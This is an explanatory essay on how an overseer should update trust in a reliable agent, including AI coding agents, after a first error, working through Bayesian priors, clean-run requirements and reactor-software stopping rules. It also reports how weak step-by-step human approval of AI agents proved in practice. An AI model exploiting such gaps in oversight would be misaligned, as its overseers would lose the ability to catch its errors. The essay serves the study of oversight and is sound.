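# How Oversight Should Respond When a Reliable Agent Makes an Error

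## The decision after a first error

Even reliable people, machines and AI systems eventually make mistakes. When one does, the overseer, who answers for the agent's work, has to decide how far to lower their estimate of its reliability and how closely to check it from then on. Statisticians and safety engineers have worked out answers for simple cases, and psychologists have measured how people actually react.

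Suppose an agent does 999 tasks correctly and then fails the 1,000th, with an overseer checking every result. The overseer can accept one error in 1,000 tasks, and estimates that the agent would fail about 1 task in 20 if it had deteriorated.

A standard of 1 in 1,000 is realistic. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe software that had to shut down a nuclear reactor safely whenever conditions required it, with a design requirement of a 1 in 1,000 probability of failure each time. They call that target comparatively modest, since the reactor had other safeguards, including a simple secondary system that used no software.

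The overseer has roughly four options: carry on as before, check a larger share of the agent's work before it takes effect, restrict the agent by requiring approval for things it used to do alone, or withdraw it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of how people supervise AI agents, gives a similar list (pausing, redirecting, revising, rolling back, shutting down). Rolling back differs slightly because it undoes the damage from this error, which the overseer will usually want to do whatever they conclude about the agent.

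### Why AI agents make the question pressing

An AI agent here means an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by running code, sending messages or operating other software. People increasingly let such agents work without approving each step. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code, its coding agent, for several subscription plans, so that an automated check reviews each action instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users were approving 97% of the prompts anyway, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed. The high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among ordinary ones. Only 13.6% of them refused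 it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. These are a company's figures about its own product, but they suggest that step-by-step approval was a weaker safeguard than it seemed.

Users also approve fewer actions manually as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let Claude Code run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Some of that increase may come from people changing a default they disliked. The experienced users were still watching the agent, since they interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users.

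*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities, says overseers should relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability, because humans cannot approve every action in a long chain. The report adds that governance lags behind the way people grant and adjust autonomy. A rule for relaxing approval needs a matching rule for what to do when the agent makes an error, as it eventually will. Passi and Singh regard failure as a normal part of agentic systems and expect better agents to make it rarer but not eliminate it. They add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because the people watching it grow complacent.

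### Terms

An error here is a single task whose outcome falls short of the required standard. Engineers usually call this a failure. For example, *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997) reserves "error" for human slips and faulty internal states of the software.

The definition depends on what counts as one task. Suppose a task has 50 steps, the agent gets each step wrong 1 time in 1,000, and any wrong step spoils the result. The agent then fails 1 − 0.999^50 of its tasks, or 4.9%, which is almost exactly the rate of the degraded agent in the example. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes more generally that errors compound over long horizons. A figure of 1 in 1,000 therefore means little unless we know whether it applies to steps or to whole tasks, and in the example it applies to whole tasks.

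The error rate is the probability that the agent gets a task wrong. Nobody can observe it directly. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only direct way to measure reliability is to watch the system for long enough, either in operation or in a faithful simulation. The overseer has a track record, which consists of the past tasks whose outcomes they checked and the number of errors among them. Here, 1 error in 1,000 tasks gives an observed frequency of 0.1%, but the actual error rate could be higher or lower.

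A clean run is consecutive checked tasks with no error. The agent had a clean run of 999 before its mistake. A short clean run is weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that fails 1 task in 20 still has a 36% chance of getting through 20 tasks without an error (0.95^20). Its chance of getting through 100 without an error is only 0.6%.

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable an observation is under one hypothesis as under another. A degraded agent fails a given task with probability 0.05 and an agent exactly at the standard fails with probability 0.001, so a single error is 50 times as probable if the agent has degraded. A single correct result is only weak evidence that the agent is acceptable, because its probability is 0.999 for an agent at the standard and 0.95 for a degraded one.

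The prior is the probability the overseer gives to a hypothesis before the new evidence, and the posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Suppose that just before the 1,000th task the overseer thought there was 1 chance in 100 that the agent was in its degraded state, and otherwise took it to be at the standard. By Bayes' rule, they multiply those odds of 1 to 99 by the likelihood ratio of 50, which gives 50 to 99, a posterior of 34%. An overseer who started at 1 in 1,000 and also applied the rule correctly to the same error would arrive at 50 to 999, or about 5%, which is about a seventh of the first overseer's posterior.

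### The simplest model

Most of the arithmetic of reliability starts from a very plain picture. The agent has one error rate, p, and each task is a separate draw with that probability of going wrong. The probability of a clean run of n tasks is

(1 − p)^n

and the probability of exactly r errors in n tasks is

C(n, r) × p^r × (1 − p)^(n − r)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to place r errors among n tasks. Littlewood and Wright use this model for the reactor software. It assumes that:

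- tasks are independent, so that the outcome of one leaves the probability of error on every other unchanged;
- the error rate is fixed, the same on the 1,000th task as on the first;
- the overseer sees every outcome and judges it correctly.

To apply an estimate to future work, one must also assume that future tasks come from the same mix as past ones. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, sets out much the same conditions for software and insists that an assessor establish them before using the formulas. An error can itself be a sign that one of the conditions is false, but the formulas are exact when the conditions hold.

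### Why the intuitive answers conflict

To judge how surprising one error in 1,000 tasks is, we can calculate the chance of at least one error. The calculation is easiest to follow with larger probabilities. The textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) uses the example of a test that fails in 10% of runs. The chance that five runs all succeed is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance of at least one failure is 41%.

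In the example, an agent that exactly meets the standard gets each task right with probability 0.999. The probability that it gets all 1,000 tasks right is 0.999^1000, or 36.8%, so it has a 63.2% chance of making at least one error. The table gives the corresponding figures for better and worse agents.

| True error rate | No error in 1,000 tasks | Exactly one | Two or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
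| 1 in 10,000 | 90.5% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 60.6% | 30.3% | 9.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36.8% | 36.8% | 26.4% |
| 1 in 500 | 13.5% | 27.1% | 59.4% |
| 1 in 20 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

One natural reaction to the error is therefore to do nothing. The overseer accepted a standard that allows one error per 1,000 tasks, and the agent made one error in 1,000 tasks. An overseer who tightened oversight after every such error would, more often than not, tighten it on an acceptable agent within its first 1,000 tasks.

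It is also natural to react the opposite way and treat the error as important. Before the 1,000th task, the overseer had never seen this agent fail, and the record was consistent with an agent that never would. The error rules that out. It is the overseer's only direct evidence that the agent is fallible, and a degraded agent is 50 times more likely to produce it than an acceptable one. Dismissing it because errors happen seems to ignore the one informative event in a long record.

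Some people favor discarding the agent's earlier record, fixing whatever went wrong, and making the agent pass its original test again from the beginning. Littlewood and Wright show that this can be more lenient than keeping the whole record and counting the error.

I think the 63% figure does not require overseers to choose between dismissing the error and treating it as cause for alarm, because it measures something narrower than it appears to.

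[Correction: the paragraph just above is garbled and should read: "The 63% figure cannot settle the matter between the shrug and the alarm, because it answers a narrower question than it seems to."]

An agent that just meets a standard of one error per 1,000 tasks has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 1,000 tasks. An agent with twice that error rate has an 86% chance. Because these chances are fairly close, a single error is only weak evidence of which agent the overseer has. The 63% figure should not be read as the probability that an agent meets the standard given that it has made an error.

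### Four questions

Much of the conflict goes away once the overseer separates four questions:

- What is the agent's error rate?
- Does the agent meet the standard?
- Has the agent changed?
- What should the overseer do?

An estimated error rate below 1 in 1,000 does not establish that the agent meets the standard, because the overseer may still be far from sure that the true rate is that low. In the example, the overseer had little reason to be certain even before the mistake. If the 1,000th task had gone well, the record would have had no errors, but an agent with twice the acceptable error rate would produce such a record 13.5% of the time.

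Whether an agent has become less reliable is a separate question from whether it meets the standard. An agent's error rate can rise from 1 in 10,000 tasks to 1 in 2,000 and still meet the standard, while another agent can miss the standard from its first day without ever getting worse. In the simple model, a failure on the 3rd task counts as much as one on the 1,000th, but the position of the error matters a great deal if the concern is a recent breakdown. If the error comes on the 1,000th task, the 999 correct results before it make it very unlikely that the agent was degraded throughout, but they are almost no evidence against a breakdown just before the last task. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) analysed 2,611 scored recordings of an AI agent that conducts job interviews and found that its measured reliability shifted materially even between the updates its engineers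 had logged.

Two overseers with the same priors and the same record should reach the same beliefs about the error rate, the standard and the possibility of change. What they should do also depends on the consequences of each response. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* ties the need for controls to the stakes of an agent's actions, how reversible they are, and how much the agent's design lets it do. A 34% chance of degradation might be tolerable in an agent that drafts meeting summaries but not in one that transfers money.

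The statistician Richard Royall made a related distinction. *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014), a blog post sceptical of his wider theory, lists his three questions as what to believe, how to act, and whether the data are evidence for a claim. In the example, the likelihood ratio of 50 measures evidence and the posterior of 34% measures belief, but neither is a decision about how to act.

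Zhang and Esposito build this separation into their model of a firm that runs an AI agent. The firm estimates the agent's reliability, which it cannot observe directly and which may change. It then chooses how often to evaluate the agent and how much to repair it, to minimise the combined cost of failures, evaluation and repair. Evaluation therefore has no value if its results cannot change what the firm does. *READY or Not* (2026) likewise distinguishes an agent's own performance from the reliability of the whole deployed system, which also depends on when humans intervene and how effectively.

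In the reactor case, Littlewood and Wright point out that if testers had let the software run on after a failure without fixing the fault, it might eventually have given enough correct responses to show with 99% confidence that it met the 1-in-1,000 requirement. They still thought it reasonable for a regulator to refuse a licence to safety-critical software with a known fault, whatever the statistics showed.

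## How one error changes the estimated error rate

Dividing an agent's errors by its tasks gives a poor estimate of its error rate when errors are rare. After 999 clean tasks, the estimate is zero, which isn't credible. *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data* (Breitung and Maes, 2015) describes a public dispute in which one side called a set of Canadian gas pipeline joints absolutely safe because the site had no reported failures. To be cautious, some analysts enter one failure in place of zero. An overseer who did this would have practically the same estimate before and after the agent's first real error.

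The Bayesian alternative is to spread a prior over all the possible error rates and update it with each outcome.

### Updating step by step

The usual prior is a beta distribution, a family of curves over the values from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers, a and b, fix the shape of the curve. Its height at an error rate p is proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

and its mean is a/(a + b). The mean is also the probability that the overseer should give to an error on the next task, so it is the natural single estimate.

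A run of n clean tasks followed by one error has probability (1 − p)^n × p. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this expression, which only changes the exponents. Each clean task adds 1 to b, and each error adds 1 to a. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, therefore interpret a Beta(a, b) prior as equivalent to having already seen a errors in a + b cases. The estimate moves as follows:

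- before any tasks, it is a/(a + b);
- after n clean tasks, it is a/(a + b + n);
- after the error, it is (a + 1)/(a + b + n + 1).

Dividing the last estimate by the one before it gives

(1 + 1/a) × (a + b + n)/(a + b + n + 1)

After a long record, the right-hand fraction is almost exactly 1, so one error multiplies the estimate by about 1 + 1/a, which doesn't depend on the record's length. A long clean run lowers the estimate but doesn't reduce the proportional increase from an error.

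Now suppose the agent gets the next m tasks right. The estimate is back where it was before the error when

(a + 1)/(a + b + n + 1 + m) = a/(a + b + n)

and solving for m gives

m = (a + b + n)/a − 1

After an error, the number of clean tasks an agent needs to bring its estimated error rate back down to the earlier level is 1 divided by that earlier estimate, minus 1. The lower the estimate was, the longer the recovery takes. If the overseer expected one failure in 500 tasks, the agent needs 499 clean tasks to recover. If the overseer expected one in 10,000, it needs 9,999.

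### The running example

With a = b = 1, the prior is uniform, so every error rate from 0 to 1 is considered equally likely. After 999 clean tasks, the estimate is 1/1,001, or 0.0999%. An error on the 1,000th task nearly doubles it to 2/1,002, or 0.1996%. The agent then needs another 1,000 clean tasks to bring the estimate back down to 2/2,002, which equals 1/1,001.

The rule treats successes and errors alike, adding 1 to the count of whichever occurs. If the agent had got the 1,000th task right, the estimate would have fallen from 1/1,001 to 1/1,002. The error raised it 1,000 times as far as a success would have lowered it, but just before the task the overseer also thought a success 1,000 times as likely as an error. The expected change was therefore zero, as it must be for anyone who follows Bayes' rule, because an overseer who expected the estimate to rise on average should have raised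 it already. The estimate rises quickly after an error and falls slowly afterwards because errors are rare. When people's trust falls quickly and recovers slowly, that pattern alone is not evidence of a bias.

By the overseer's own calculation, the agent will probably make another error before it completes the 1,000 clean tasks needed to restore its old estimated error rate, and each further error adds another 1,000 clean tasks to the requirement. Littlewood (2000) points out in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that a system that has run without failure for some period has only a 50:50 chance of surviving another period of the same length. Similarly, under the uniform prior, the agent had a 50% chance of completing the next 1,000 tasks without error after 999 clean ones, but has only a 25% chance after the error.

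An overseer who doubts that the agent's error rate has stayed fixed may want to discount old evidence.

### Laplace's rule and the objection to it

The uniform-prior estimate comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace's 18th-century rule of succession, which states that if an event has happened m times in a row, the probability that it will happen again is (m + 1)/(m + 2). For an agent with r errors in n tasks, the same reasoning gives an estimated error rate of (r + 1)/(n + 2). Engineers still use this estimate. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses it to estimate the probability of a detection failure from 1,000 re-enactments of a rare traffic encounter on a test track.

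Laplace illustrated the rule with the sunrise. Taking recorded history as 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, he put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to 1. Later writers ridiculed him for it, but the rule was for a person who knows nothing except the record. In *The Rule of Succession* (1989), a history of the debate, Zabell points out that they usually left out the next sentence, where Laplace added that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands why the sun rises.

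The main objection to a uniform prior is that few overseers are in that position. The prior implies that a new agent will get its first task wrong with probability one half, and it puts half its weight on error rates above 50%. Overseers would not deploy an agent they thought was that unreliable.

The objection also has a technical version. A prior that is flat on one scale is not flat on another, as *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) shows for three standard choices. Laplace's prior (a = b = 1) is flat in the error rate itself, the Jeffreys prior (a = b = 0.5) in a trigonometric transformation of it, and the Haldane prior (a and b approaching 0) in the logarithm of the odds. All three are supposed to express ignorance, yet a first error doubles the estimate under Laplace's prior and triples it under the Jeffreys prior. Under the Haldane prior, the estimate is zero before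 that error, so the relative increase has no limit.

*Bayesian Estimation and Regularization Techniques in Categorical Data Analysis* (2025) defends the rule's uniform prior on the grounds that it has the largest entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, of any continuous distribution between 0 and 1. This defence is weak, because this kind of entropy also depends on the scale one chooses. Augustus De Morgan, Laplace's chief advocate in 19th-century England, more modestly treated the probabilities of continued success that the rule gives as minimum values, which other knowledge could raise. That is a reasonable defence of the rule as a cautious starting point, but it does not establish how far an overseer should move the estimate after an error.

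The 20th-century replies did not give a unique answer. The Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson derived a more general rule from weaker assumptions. For two outcomes it gives (r + k)/(n + 2k), where k can be any positive number. This k is the a of the beta prior, so Johnson's argument leaves open the number that determines the overseer's reaction. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti then showed that the prior matters less as evidence accumulates. After a long enough record, anyone who thinks the order of the outcomes is irrelevant will expect the future frequency to be close to the past one, with almost any prior.

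De Finetti's result offers limited reassurance here because the record of a thousand tasks contains only one error, and the relative accuracy of the estimate depends mostly on the number of errors. Before the error, the estimate from Laplace's prior is twice the one from the Jeffreys prior. After one error it is a third higher, and after ten errors (in a correspondingly longer record) it would be only about 5% higher. Collecting more error-free tasks would not remove the relative effect of the choice of a.

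By contrast, the choice of b hardly changes the effect of one error. Keeping a = 1 but raising b to 100 answers the valid complaint that the prior gives a new agent even odds of failure. The prior then expects about one error in 100 tasks, but one error still doubles the estimate, from 1/1,100 to 2/1,101.

### How much depends on the prior

The table applies three priors to the same record of 999 clean tasks and one error. In the last row, b = 9,990 makes the prior's mean exactly 1 in 1,000.

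| Prior | Estimate before the error | Estimate after | Multiplied by | Clean tasks to undo it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | 0.050% | 0.150% | 3.0 | 1,999 |
| a = 1, b = 1 | 0.100% | 0.200% | 2.0 | 1,000 |
| a = 10, b = 9,990 | 0.091% | 0.100% | 1.1 | 1,099 |

With a strong prior (a = 10), one error barely raises the estimated error rate, but the estimate still takes more than 1,000 error-free tasks to return to its earlier level.

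Existing practice is little help in choosing which row to use. *Bayesian Statistics* (2024), a review for reliability engineers, finds no consistent choice of parameters in published studies. Two of its examples are equivalent to a = 1, b = 3 and a = 0.8, b = 7.2. After a long run without errors, one error would multiply the estimate by 2 in the first case and by 2.25 in the second.

Suppose the overseer thinks of the agent as one member of a population of comparable agents whose error rates follow a beta distribution. Then a determines how much those rates vary, because when error rates are low, the standard deviation is roughly the mean divided by the square root of a. With a = 10, the standard deviation is about a third of the mean, so the agents are much alike and a single error is mostly bad luck. With a = 0.5, it is 1.4 times the mean. The population then contains many excellent agents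 and some poor ones, and an error is useful evidence about which kind the overseer has.

This suggests a way to estimate *a* from data. Suppose 20 comparable agents are each checked on 1,000 tasks, and their error counts have an average of 2 and a variance of 4. If all the agents had the same error rate, chance alone would produce a variance of about 2, so the other 2 must come from real differences between them. Dividing the squared average by this excess gives *a* = 4/2 = 2, and an average error rate of 2 in 1,000 then requires *b* = 998. Under this prior, the error on the 1,000th task raises the estimate from 0.10% to 0.15%. If the overseer didn't subtract the variance due to chance, they would get *a* = 1 and overreact to the error by treating luck as a difference between agents.

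Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, develop a fuller version for families of similar software products, in which *a* and *b* are uncertain. They consider a new product whose three predecessors have each handled 10 million demands without a failure. Under one of their broad priors, this evidence raises the new product's chance of surviving 10 million demands from 6% to 75%. If the assessor instead knew only that the product itself had handled 10 million demands without a failure, the figure would be 96%. The predecessors' records help less because an assessor can learn a lot about three products from their long records, but little about how much such products differ, which is what *a* measures.

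### Priors that overreact

Another approach is to ask the overseer for a few summary judgements and fit a and b to them. Winkler and colleagues do this for a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before an X-ray. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, so they set the prior mean at 0.15%. They also assume a 95% chance that the true risk is below 0.75%. Fitting the prior to these two judgements gives a = 0.042 and b = 27.96. After 167 patients with no reaction, the estimated risk is 0.022%.

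If the next patient had a reaction, the estimate would jump to 0.53%, about 25 times as high, although they do not work this out. The jump is so large because a is very small, which puts about two-thirds of the prior on risks below one in a million. A doctor who gave those two summary judgements probably would not mean to claim that. The judgements concern the average and the upper end of the range, but how much the estimate changes after a first bad outcome depends heavily on the lower end.

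Xue, Zito and Miller (2024) describe the general problem in *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary*. People who want a vague prior around a small value often fix the mean there and make a + b small, but the resulting curve piles up next to zero instead of spreading out around that value. With a mean of 0.001 and a + b = 1, a is only 0.001. An overseer with this prior would estimate one error in a million tasks after the 999 clean ones, and one in 1,000 after the error. Xue and colleagues propose choosing, among curves with the same a + b, the one that is highest at the target value. In this example, that makes a about 0.14, and the error multiplies the estimate by about 8. That is still a big jump, but the overseer no longer starts out almost certain, by accident, that the agent is perfect.

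Some people do hold that belief deliberately. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed giving a separate probability to the hypothesis that a pattern has no exceptions. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) shows that if this hypothesis starts at one half, with a uniform prior otherwise, the chance of an exception after n clean cases is 1/(n + 2)², where Laplace's rule gives 1/(n + 2). For the agent in the example, that is about one in a million. A single error refutes the hypothesis and leaves Laplace's estimate of 2/1,002, which is 2,000 times as high. Such a prior may suit a mathematical conjecture or a very simple device. For a person or a complex AI system, the overseer usually knows in advance that perfection is not a realistic possibility, so the first error should not raise the estimate this sharply.

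### Relative change, absolute change and upper bounds

Under the uniform prior, the estimate has doubled, but it has risen by only a tenth of a percentage point. The overseer should now expect about two errors in the next 1,000 tasks instead of one. If every error does the same harm, the expected harm rises by the harm of one error per 1,000 tasks, and the overseer should weigh this absolute change against the effort of extra checking.

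The absolute rise is roughly 1/(a + b + n), so a long record reduces it but does not reduce the relative jump. If the agent had failed its 10th task after nine successes, the estimate under the uniform prior would have risen from 9.1% to 16.7%. That relative jump is slightly smaller than the one on the 1,000th task, but the absolute jump is about 76 times as large.

A cautious overseer may prefer an upper bound to the mean, such as an error rate that they are 95% sure the agent does not exceed. For a clean record of n tasks, this bound is about 3.0/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided n is above 30. The chance of no errors is approximately e^(−x), where x is n times the error rate, and setting this equal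 to 0.05 gives x ≈ 3.0. With one error, the equation becomes e^(−x) × (1 + x) = 0.05, and the bound is about 4.7/n.

In the example, the bound rises by 58%, from 0.30% to 0.47%, while the mean doubles. The bound rises proportionally less because it already accounted for the possibility that the clean run was lucky.

The 95% can mean two things. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that on the classical reading, software worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing all its tests. On the Bayesian reading, the assessor is 95% sure that the software is better than the bound. The two bounds are nearly equal under a uniform prior, but only the Bayesian one depends on the prior. One error raises it from 0.19% to 0.39% under the Jeffreys prior, but only from 0.14% to 0.15% under a prior with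 a = 10 and b = 9,990.

Using the upper bound on an error rate as the estimate can make another risk look too small. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, in a screening programme that had until then produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no positives. To know how worried to be, the family needed the test's false-positive rate. With a prior of a = 1 and b = 999, the mean rate was 1 in 14,000, which gave a 5.3% chance that she had the disorder. The rule-of-three bound puts the false-positive rate higher, which lowers that chance to 1.8%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also warns that pessimism accumulates when analysts combine several bounds. An overseer who adds up the 95% bounds for ten agents will usually get a total well above what 95% confidence requires.

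The mean can mislead as well. Littlewood and Wright's 1995 paper compares two priors for a product that has just survived 10 million demands. The first gives a mean failure probability of 4% and the second gives 0.05%, yet the first gives the product a slightly better chance of surviving another 10 million demands, 96% against 94%. This is because the first prior combines a large chance that the product is almost perfect with a small chance that it is terrible, and the terrible cases account for most of the mean. An overseer who wants to know how many errors to expect should use the mean, but one who needs a long run without errors should calculate the probability of that run directly. An overseer who can defend only part of a prior can use the worst answer consistent with that part, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) do in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian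 Inference Problems*.

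## How long a clean run to require after an error

An overseer who has lowered their estimate of an agent's reliability after an error has to decide how long a clean run to require before restoring it. Littlewood and Wright worked this out after a discussion about the reactor software mentioned earlier.

A demand is an occasion on which the software has to shut the reactor down. The utility company volunteered to show, separately from the licensing process, that the software would fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, and it owned a simulator that could produce realistic ones. Software with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has only a 1% chance of handling about 4,600 demands in a row without failing, so a clean run of that length gives 99% confidence that the true rate is lower. The exact requirement is 4,603 demands by the classical calculation and 4,602 by a Bayesian calculation with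 a uniform prior.

If the software failed during the test, engineers would have to find and remove the fault. The proposal was to treat the repaired software as completely new and repeat the same test. The regulator considered this conservative, because the software would get no credit for the demands it had handled before the failure.

But the failure would not count against the software either. If testers keep repeating the test and ignore the failed attempts, even poor software will eventually pass. Software that fails 1 demand in 500, twice the permitted rate, has about 1 chance in 10,000 of passing on each attempt.

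### Requiring a bound on the error rate

Under Littlewood and Wright's first rule, the assessor keeps a single count of demands and failures from the start of testing, and stops when they are 99% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. With a uniform prior, the 99% upper bound after one failure in N demands is about 6.64/N, by the same calculation that gave 4.7/N for 95%. It falls to 1 in 1,000 at about 6,640 demands (6,635 exactly). One failure therefore adds 2,033 demands to the original 4,602, whenever it happens. The next clean run has to make up the rest of the total, which is 6,634 demands after a failure on the first demand, 5,635 after one on the 1,000th, and 2,033 after one on the 4,602nd.

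If the software fails on demand 2,033, the next clean run must be 4,602 demands, the same as the original test. If it fails earlier, repeating the original test is too lenient. For example, if it fails on the first demand and then handles 4,602 correctly, the assessor should be only 94.4% sure that it meets the standard. The first failure usually comes before demand 2,033, since software with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 demands has an 87% chance of failing at least once by then.

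A second failure raises the total number of demands required to 8,402, and a third raises it to 10,041. If the software first fails on demand 1,200, it then needs 5,435 clean demands (the paper mistakenly gives 5,335). If it fails again 2,500 demands later, it needs another 4,702. The process may never end, which is reasonable because the software may never be good enough.

### Requiring a prediction about future tasks

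Littlewood and Wright see a weakness in this first rule. An assessor may be 99% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but if the assessor is wrong, the rate could be anything up to 100%. The people who rely on the reactor want to know how likely the software is to get through its future demands, which the rule doesn't measure.

Their second rule therefore requires a stated probability that the software will handle a given number of future demands without failing. To make the rules comparable, they set the requirement at a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 demands, which software with no failures would also meet after 4,602 demands. With one failure, the total rises to 9,229. Any failure in the original test makes the next test longer than the first, because even a failure on the last demand, number 4,602, means the software needs 4,627 more clean demands.

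The two rules differ because the first depends on the posterior's 99% upper bound and the second on its mean. The second rule uses the chance of a failure in the next 46 demands, which is roughly 46 times the mean failure rate. Under a uniform prior, the first failure doubles that mean, so the total number of demands has to roughly double to bring it back down. The same failure raises the 99% upper bound by only about 44%, so the total under the first rule also rises by about 44%.

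The table applies several requirements to the agent that fails its 1,000th task, all with a uniform prior.

| Requirement | Total tasks with no error | Total with one error | Still needed after task 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean error rate of at most 1 in 1,000 | 998 | 1,998 | 998 |
| 99% sure the rate is below 1 in 1,000 | 4,602 | 6,635 | 5,635 |
| 99% chance of no error in the next 46 tasks | 4,602 | 9,229 | 8,229 |
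| 82% chance of no error in the next 1,000 tasks | 4,602 | 9,681 | 8,681 |

An overseer could describe any of these runs as showing that the agent is reliable again, but the longest is almost nine times the shortest. The longer ones are also hard to complete. An agent with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 0.4% chance of getting 5,635 tasks in a row right. Even an agent with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 has only a 57% chance of completing that run, and a 44% chance of completing a run of 8,229.

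Littlewood and Wright prefer the second rule for safety-critical systems, partly because it always lengthens the test after a failure. But that property depends on the uniform prior. With a prior of a = 2 and b = 1, the software would need 9,228 clean demands at first, and if it failed on the last of them, it would need only about 4,600 more. The better argument for the second rule is that it concerns what users care about, whether the system will work when they need it.

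### Credit for repairs

Both rules treat the repaired software as exactly as reliable as it was before the repair. Littlewood and Wright defend this because nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed to the failure rate. The little evidence they had suggested that individual faults' contributions vary by several orders of magnitude and can be very small. A fault that has already caused a failure is more likely to be one of the larger ones, so giving no credit for the repair is probably pessimistic on average. But the assessor has no minimum figure for the improvement.

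A repair can also leave the fault in place, but engineers will normally find out when they rerun the case that failed. A more serious risk is that the repair introduces a new fault, which could make the software worse by any amount. This risk was the original reason for treating repaired software as new. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that their model leaves it out and say that adding it would not be easy.

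The second rule still gives some protection, because its next clean run is always longer than 4,602 demands and so would also satisfy the original test for new software. The first rule does not give this protection after a late failure. A run of 2,033 clean demands is enough only if the 4,601 successes before the repair still count as evidence about the repaired software. If they don't, the 2,033 demands give 87% confidence instead of 99%. An overseer who uses the first rule but distrusts the repair could require the longer of the two runs set by the rule and the original test.

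### Taking the worst prior

All of these figures assume a uniform prior, which few overseers could defend. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only part of a prior. The assessor states the beliefs they can justify, such as being 90% sure that the error rate is at most 1 in 10,000. Many priors are consistent with that statement, so the method finds the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence in the claim, and the assessor uses that figure.

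Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended the method to records that contain failures. Their assessor has some confidence that the system meets an ambitious target and is certain that its failure rate is not below some tiny floor. The worst prior consistent with these beliefs puts all its weight on two failure rates. For a clean record, one is the target itself, which is the highest rate that still meets it, and the other is just above the claimed bound, where an unacceptable system is hardest to distinguish from a good one.

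Suppose the overseer in the running example starts out 90% sure that the agent's error rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and wants to be 95% sure that it is below 1 in 1,000. The worst prior consistent with that starting belief puts 90% on a rate of 1 in 10,000 and 10% on a rate just above 1 in 1,000. The odds in the agent's favour start at 9 to 1 and reach the required 19 to 1 after 830 clean tasks, so the agent has passed by task 999, when the overseer's confidence is 95.7%. With a uniform prior, it would take about 3,000 clean tasks to pass.

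Then the agent fails the 1,000th task. A good agent is one-tenth as likely as a bad one to make this error, so under the same prior, confidence that the agent is good falls to 69%. About 2,400 more clean tasks would bring it back to 95%.

However, that prior is no longer the worst one. If the overseer cannot rule out an error rate as low as one in a million, the worst prior puts its 90% at that rate, because an agent that good would almost never make an error. Confidence then falls to 2.4%, and the agent needs 6,660 more clean tasks.

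Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, defend changing the prior after seeing the error, which may seem illegitimate. They argue that the assessor need not hold the worst prior, only that someone with the same stated beliefs could have held it beforehand and that person's doubts would now be justified. This defence is fair if the aim is to convince a sceptic, but the 2.4% is far too low as the overseer's own best estimate.

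The gap between 2,400 and 6,660 tasks comes entirely from what the overseer can establish about how often good agents make errors. To justify the shorter run, the overseer would need evidence that even good agents of this kind make an error about once in 10,000 tasks.

### Demonstrating that autonomous vehicles are safe

By the same calculations, a very low permitted failure rate requires a much longer clean run. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. According to a RAND Corporation study that Zhao and colleagues use for comparison, an autonomous vehicle would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020 that Waymo had driven just over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads.

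Strong prior evidence can shorten the test. If an assessor is 90% confident that the vehicle is 100 times safer than human drivers, the worst-case method requires 69 million miles. If the assessor is only 10% confident, it requires 476 million. The higher confidence might come from a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The method is therefore not always stricter than the classical calculation, but the shorter test is justified only if the evidence supports 90% confidence.

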